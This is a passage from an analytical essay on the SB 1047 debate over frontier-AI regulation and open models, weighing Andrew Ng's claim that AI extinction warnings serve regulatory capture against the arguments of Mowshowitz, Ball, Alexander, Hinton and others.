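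Alexander conceded the same thing about the earlier text. He wrote that once models can help build nuclear weapons or carry out $500 million hacks, companies won't be able to release them openly unless someone invents safeguards that users can't remove. His reaction to that outcome was "Sounds . . . good?"

Mowshowitz, whose guide doesn't mention Ng, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If jailbreaks are inevitable, he argues, developers should assume that some users will break the safeguards and should test the model with them broken. In *AI #78* he compares releasing a model with safeguards to selling someone a gun with the safety on, since the buyer can turn the safety off. If a model is too dangerous to release without working safeguards, he thinks the problem is the release plan rather than the law.

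Supporters of the bill had the stronger argument on whether its shutdown requirement would ban open source, as opponents often said it would. Wiener said that developers had no duty to shut down copies that had left their possession, and the final text confirmed this. Mowshowitz called this a special exemption for open models from an important safety rule.

He is less convincing when he argues that the bill couldn't threaten open models because carelessness was already illegal. By his own account, published protocols and audits would have made it easier for victims to prove carelessness, and the attorney general would have gained clear authority to sue. He also says only that he believes existing law already made developers responsible for modified copies. A statute that made developers clearly responsible would change the risk they take when they publish a model.

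How much this matters depends on how valuable open models are. The benefits Ng sees in them for safety research and competition are real, and the bill's supporters tended to pass over them quickly. Those benefits are a reason against a law vague enough to scare developers away from releasing safe models, but they don't justify publishing a model that its developer knows can take down a power grid.

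### Dean Ball's reply to Mowshowitz

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, made the argument about vagueness more carefully than Ng did. Ball had written an article criticizing the first version of the bill. After Mowshowitz criticized the article, Ball replied in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, months before Ng's letter.

Legislators eventually removed some of the provisions Ball objected to. The first version of the bill covered very large models and any that matched their performance, however little they cost, and he feared that it would apply to startups as training became cheaper. The $100 million threshold addressed that concern. He also warned that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety risked four years in prison for perjury, though he conceded that perjury usually requires a knowing lie.

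Two of Ball's arguments also applied to the final bill. Mowshowitz had said the right to modify open models was safe. Ball replied that this right is worth little if companies can't lawfully release the large models that everyone else builds on. Mowshowitz had also said nobody enforces laws to the letter. Ball answered that someone then has to decide when to enforce them, that agencies tend to stretch their powers, and that the court cases that settle a law's meaning can bankrupt a young company.

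The switch to "reasonable care" didn't remove this last worry. Mowshowitz himself says the phrase means whatever judges and juries decide it means. He sees no better alternative, because a fixed checklist would soon be out of date and strict liability would be harsher. He is probably right, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model would still have had to guess what a jury might think years later.

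### The veto and after

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 16, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*, written while the bill was on the governor's desk. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He quoted Newsom's complaint that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities," and he called the testing the bill required "security theater." He didn't mention that Newsom had also complained that the bill didn't do enough about the misuse of small models, a reason that hardly suited Ng's case. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sad times for AI safety*, called the complaint about small models disingenuous, and a commenter there replied that the demand for evidence was Newsom's better argument.

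In the same letter, Ng endorsed a research roadmap that called for more study of AI risks and more transparency about models. Mowshowitz considered SB 1047 fundamentally a transparency bill. Ball told Lawfare after the veto that openness about safety plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry." All three might have supported a law that required publication but did not address liability.

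California passed something close to that a year later. SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it leaves out SB 1047's liability for disasters. Ng's opposition to state regulation still goes beyond the flaws he saw in SB 1047, since this year he supported overriding state AI laws.

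Wiener had already answered the general argument for leaving AI regulation to the federal government in 2024. He wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress hadn't passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data."

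## Are extinction warnings a way for big companies to shape regulation?

Ng's suggestion that companies made up the fear of extinction is weak, but his warning that laws inspired by it could protect them from competition is stronger. His accusation can mean that executives don't believe their own warnings, that they believe them and also find them useful, or that the resulting laws would favor large companies whatever anyone believes. A sincere person can propose a law that creates a monopoly, so knowing whether a law's supporters are sincere does little to help us predict its effects.

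### The 2023 interview

Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction," as quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). He called this fear a weapon for lobbyists. The word "lying" appears in the interview's headline, a stronger charge than the one in his quoted remarks. The headline survives on an aggregator's page, Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023). VentureBeat put "lying" in quotation marks as though Ng had used the word, but none of his quoted sentences contains it.

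The difference matters because executives can spread a fear they sincerely hold. Days earlier, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng had written that he didn't doubt the sincerity of many people who worry about extinction. He thought others had something to gain. Individuals could earn speaking fees, nonprofits could raise money, and legislators could attract campaign contributions by acting tough on tech companies.

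Ng objected mainly to licensing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he called proposals to license AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea," though he supported "thoughtful regulation." OpenAI's Sam Altman, once Ng's student, had made such a proposal in May 2023, when he asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models.

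Geoffrey Hinton replied on X that Ng was alleging a "big-tech conspiracy," and offered himself as evidence against it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." Giving up his job is strong evidence that Hinton believes his warning, but it doesn't show what Google's lobbyists wanted. Ng had accused only some large companies, so "conspiracy" overstates what the press quoted him as saying.

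Yann LeCun, then at Meta, sided with Ng but didn't endorse the charge of dishonesty, writing, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." He thought some tech leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and too ready to trust themselves with technology they wouldn't trust to the public. He told Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by getting open research and open models banned. LeCun's version is easier to defend than the headline's because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. It also suited Meta's business interests, since the company was giving its models away.

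Ng came closest to answering Hinton in The Batch, on the day of Hinton's post. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that his greatest fear was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would let lobbyists win laws that suppress open source. He was repeating his worry about the law, and did not dispute Hinton's reason for leaving Google. The two men stayed friendly, and Ng posted a photo of himself at Hinton's retirement party.

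Ng and Hinton were still arguing about this in August 2026, on stage in Las Vegas. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that Ng accused leading AI companies of spreading fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models." Hinton distrusted the companies too, but he suspected them of wanting less regulation. He said the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that AI development is like an accelerator and regulation is like the brakes, when he thought regulation was more like the steering wheel.

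### The September 2026 interview

Ng repeated the accusation on Bloomberg TV the following month. According to Constantin, a writer for The Next Web, Ng said the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was now doing it again. The new wave of warnings began with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8. His post, which accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives, reached 150 million views. Tech workers soon parodied the post, replacing its line about extinction with absurd ones. Constantin says The Next Web's own reporting found "imitation rather than coordination."

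That is good evidence against an organized campaign of resignation posts. Anthropic would hardly have arranged one, since Coxon was attacking the company. The evidence is weaker about what executives did next. MPR News' *St. Thomas AI ethics expert* (2026) reports that within a week the heads of the top American AI companies were calling for a global slowdown. They could have used the attention without planning it. An agreement to slow down might help the leading companies stay ahead, though it might also cost them a lot of money.

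Coxon anticipated this suspicion, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a passage quoted on the Minnesota public television station TPT. He said that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check this claim, which comes from one former employee. But he had no obvious reason to flatter the companies, and executives who were exaggerating the danger for publicity would probably sound more frightened in public than in private.

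### Do they believe it?

In October 2026, Alexander made the fullest case that the warnings are sincere. He was answering cynical commentators in general rather than Ng, and he called their stories about corporate plots "clearly false."

His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Besides the survey by Grace and colleagues, he cites people who gave up money or position to speak. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit that works on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. People who resign in protest are among the most worried, so we can't infer from them what a typical researcher thinks. But they show that many warnings come from people who have no stake in a company's success or were willing to lose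 the stake they had.

Alexander also argues that the leaders who give these warnings gave them before they had companies to promote. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about AI safety strategy in October 2013, when he didn't work in tech and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly that an arms race would make companies neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

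This makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to help Anthropic. But Hedley's plan also shows why Ng's concern about the law applies even if such fears are sincere. A coalition of leading companies with government backing could easily exclude newcomers, even if its founders only wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

Finally, Alexander thinks that these corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. He has a point, because a company that says its product might kill everyone invites lawsuits, inspections and bans, and it can't be sure that the resulting rules will hurt its rivals more. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, and fear can bring in money before any regulator acts.

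Altman is the best candidate for someone who profited this way. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." By November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. One critic argued that this is how Altman would behave if he had used fear to attract support for OpenAI and stopped once safety conflicted with profit.

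The journalist Garrison Lovely largely accepted that this could have happened. He thought OpenAI had probably gained more from the hype than anyone else, but guessed that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015. Altman may also have changed his mind as the technology developed. Altman's record is consistent with sincere fear that was also good for business, which is roughly what LeCun alleged.

### What the companies ask for

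In late 2024 Lovely examined what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Like Alexander, he was addressing the accusation in general. He reasoned that if the warnings served Big Tech, its chiefs would be repeating them, but he found that most played the risk down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AI with human-level general abilities arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm who explicitly said that AI posed an existential risk.

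Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agrees with Ng about the warnings. Nvidia is one of the world's most valuable companies and makes most of the chips used to train large models. In September 2026, Huang still put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suggested that the AI leaders who warn of one had ulterior motives, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

Lovely's finding refutes the idea that Big Tech as a whole promotes fear of extinction. It does less to refute a narrower accusation against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had all said that AI could cause extinction. A company that sells access to a closed model would gain if open alternatives disappeared, whereas one that sells chips or cloud computing gains when more people develop AI.

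SB 1047 was a better test because companies had to take positions on an actual bill.

| Company | What its leader had said | Position on SB 1047 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead |
| Google | Sundar Pichai said humanity could at some point lose control of the technology | Opposed it |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid | Opposed it |
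| Anthropic | Amodei had discussed the danger since 2013 | Said its benefits likely exceeded its costs, without endorsing it |
| xAI | Musk had warned of the danger for over a decade | Musk said California should probably pass it |

Three of the large companies sided with Ng on the bill. If they had been spreading fear to get regulation, they passed up a good opportunity to get it. The two more favorable responses came from Amodei and Musk, who had long voiced worries about AI and whose own companies stood to be covered by the bill. That fits sincere concern better than a scheme to burden competitors.

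After OpenAI came out against SB 1047, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether people who had said the bill would give OpenAI and the rest of Big Tech a permanent monopoly would now take it back. They should at least have explained why OpenAI would oppose a law that guaranteed its dominance. But its opposition doesn't prove the bill was harmless to smaller rivals. A company can oppose a law even when the law would hurt its competitors more, or hold out for one it likes better. Mowshowitz himself complained that OpenAI's only specific criticism was that the bill came from a state, and challenged the company to say whether it would support the same text as a federal law.

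OpenAI did support another California bill that summer, AB 3211, which would have required companies to label AI-generated content. The company already had an unreleased watermarking system that it considered 99.9% effective, and no competitor was known to have anything similar. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI might want an advantage over its rivals, might be trying to head off other bills, or might simply think labeling was a good idea. If OpenAI was attempting regulatory capture by supporting this bill, it wasn't relying on fear of extinction.

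In his 2023 reply to Ng, quoted by SiliconANGLE, Musk said the risk came from computing clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage." That doesn't address Dean Ball's point that small developers build on large open models, and that a law might keep bigger companies from releasing them. Ball's point would hold even if every warning were sincere.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Kokotajlo wrote that advocates of laws against existential risk are "well aware" that regulation often stifles progress or leads to regulatory capture. He was frustrated that the post didn't address their reasons for wanting such laws anyway. His complaint is fair, because an argument against regulation has to weigh the risk of capture against the harm a law might prevent, and the size of that risk depends on how the law is written.

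### "Science fiction" and an "anti-AI coalition"

Ng's descriptions of his opponents have become harsher. In June 2023, he said in *Existential Risk?* that he had "high regard" for some people who thought AI could cause extinction. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that some segments of society were using "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence to advance their agendas." He also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's complaint that people had co-opted the term "AI safety" for speculative risks with little basis in science.

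"Science fiction" was a poor description of SB 1047, whose author was mainly worried about cyberattacks and new pathogens. Ng can apply it more plausibly to superintelligence, which nobody has built, but calling an argument science fiction doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Constantin points out that a single passage of the EU's AI Act lists loss of control and models that copy themselves alongside cyberattacks and disinformation. The passage is evidence that European lawmakers took loss of control seriously, but she goes too far in saying Europe "settled the argument in law," because legislators can't settle whether loss of control will happen.

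In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), Ng accused an "anti-AI coalition" of looking for whatever arguments would slow AI down. He cited a British group's study of which messages alarm the public. It found that talk of extinction largely failed, while warnings about warfare, the environment, jobs and children worked better. Ng expected many more such warnings. He was criticizing organizations that survey the public and then promote whatever turns people against AI, not people who are sincerely worried.

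*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes similar research from an advocate's perspective. It cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The essay recommends opening with something other than extinction, but insists that the public's difficulty in acting on the risk doesn't make it any smaller. This suggests an answer to Ng, though the essay isn't a reply to him. Advocates who choose the most persuasive of their real concerns are doing ordinary politics, much as Ng does when he talks to senators about blenders. They would deserve his criticism if they promoted concerns they didn't hold or exaggerated the evidence for them, but testing messages doesn't prove that they do either.

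In the same letter, Ng sensibly suggests asking whether a group's position is consistent or shifts with whatever sways the public. Amodei, Hinton and Bengio do well on this test, and Altman does worse. Amodei has been worried about the same danger since 2013, and Hinton and Bengio kept talking about extinction after Ng said his community had beaten the argument back.

Ng also compares the coalition to oil companies, which he says spent years creating fear of nuclear power. The comparison fits a company that attacks open models while selling a closed one. It fits extinction warnings less well, because the oil companies raised fears about someone else's product, while AI companies are mostly warning about their own.

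### Ng's own interests

Anyone who judges warnings by who profits from them has to apply the same standard to Ng. When he wrote in October 2023 that fear was harming students, his example came from courses designed by Kira Learning, a company in his AI Fund's portfolio, as he disclosed. He also has an interest on the other side. He sits on the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic might gain from rules that would hurt startups by restricting open models.

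Alexander insinuates something similar about LeCun when he notes in parentheses that the one "godfather" of AI who isn't worried runs a $3 billion AI company. This is no better an argument than Ng's remarks about speaking fees.

In Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the business professor Erik Gordon says Huang is "talking his own book," or promoting his own investments, but is also a genuine techno-optimist. The same may well be true of Ng, who was dismissing fears of evil AI in 2015, three years before he unveiled AI Fund. Alexander defends Amodei in a similar way, pointing out that his fears are older than Anthropic. This timing is good evidence that Ng and Amodei both mean what they say, but it doesn't show which of them is right about extinction.
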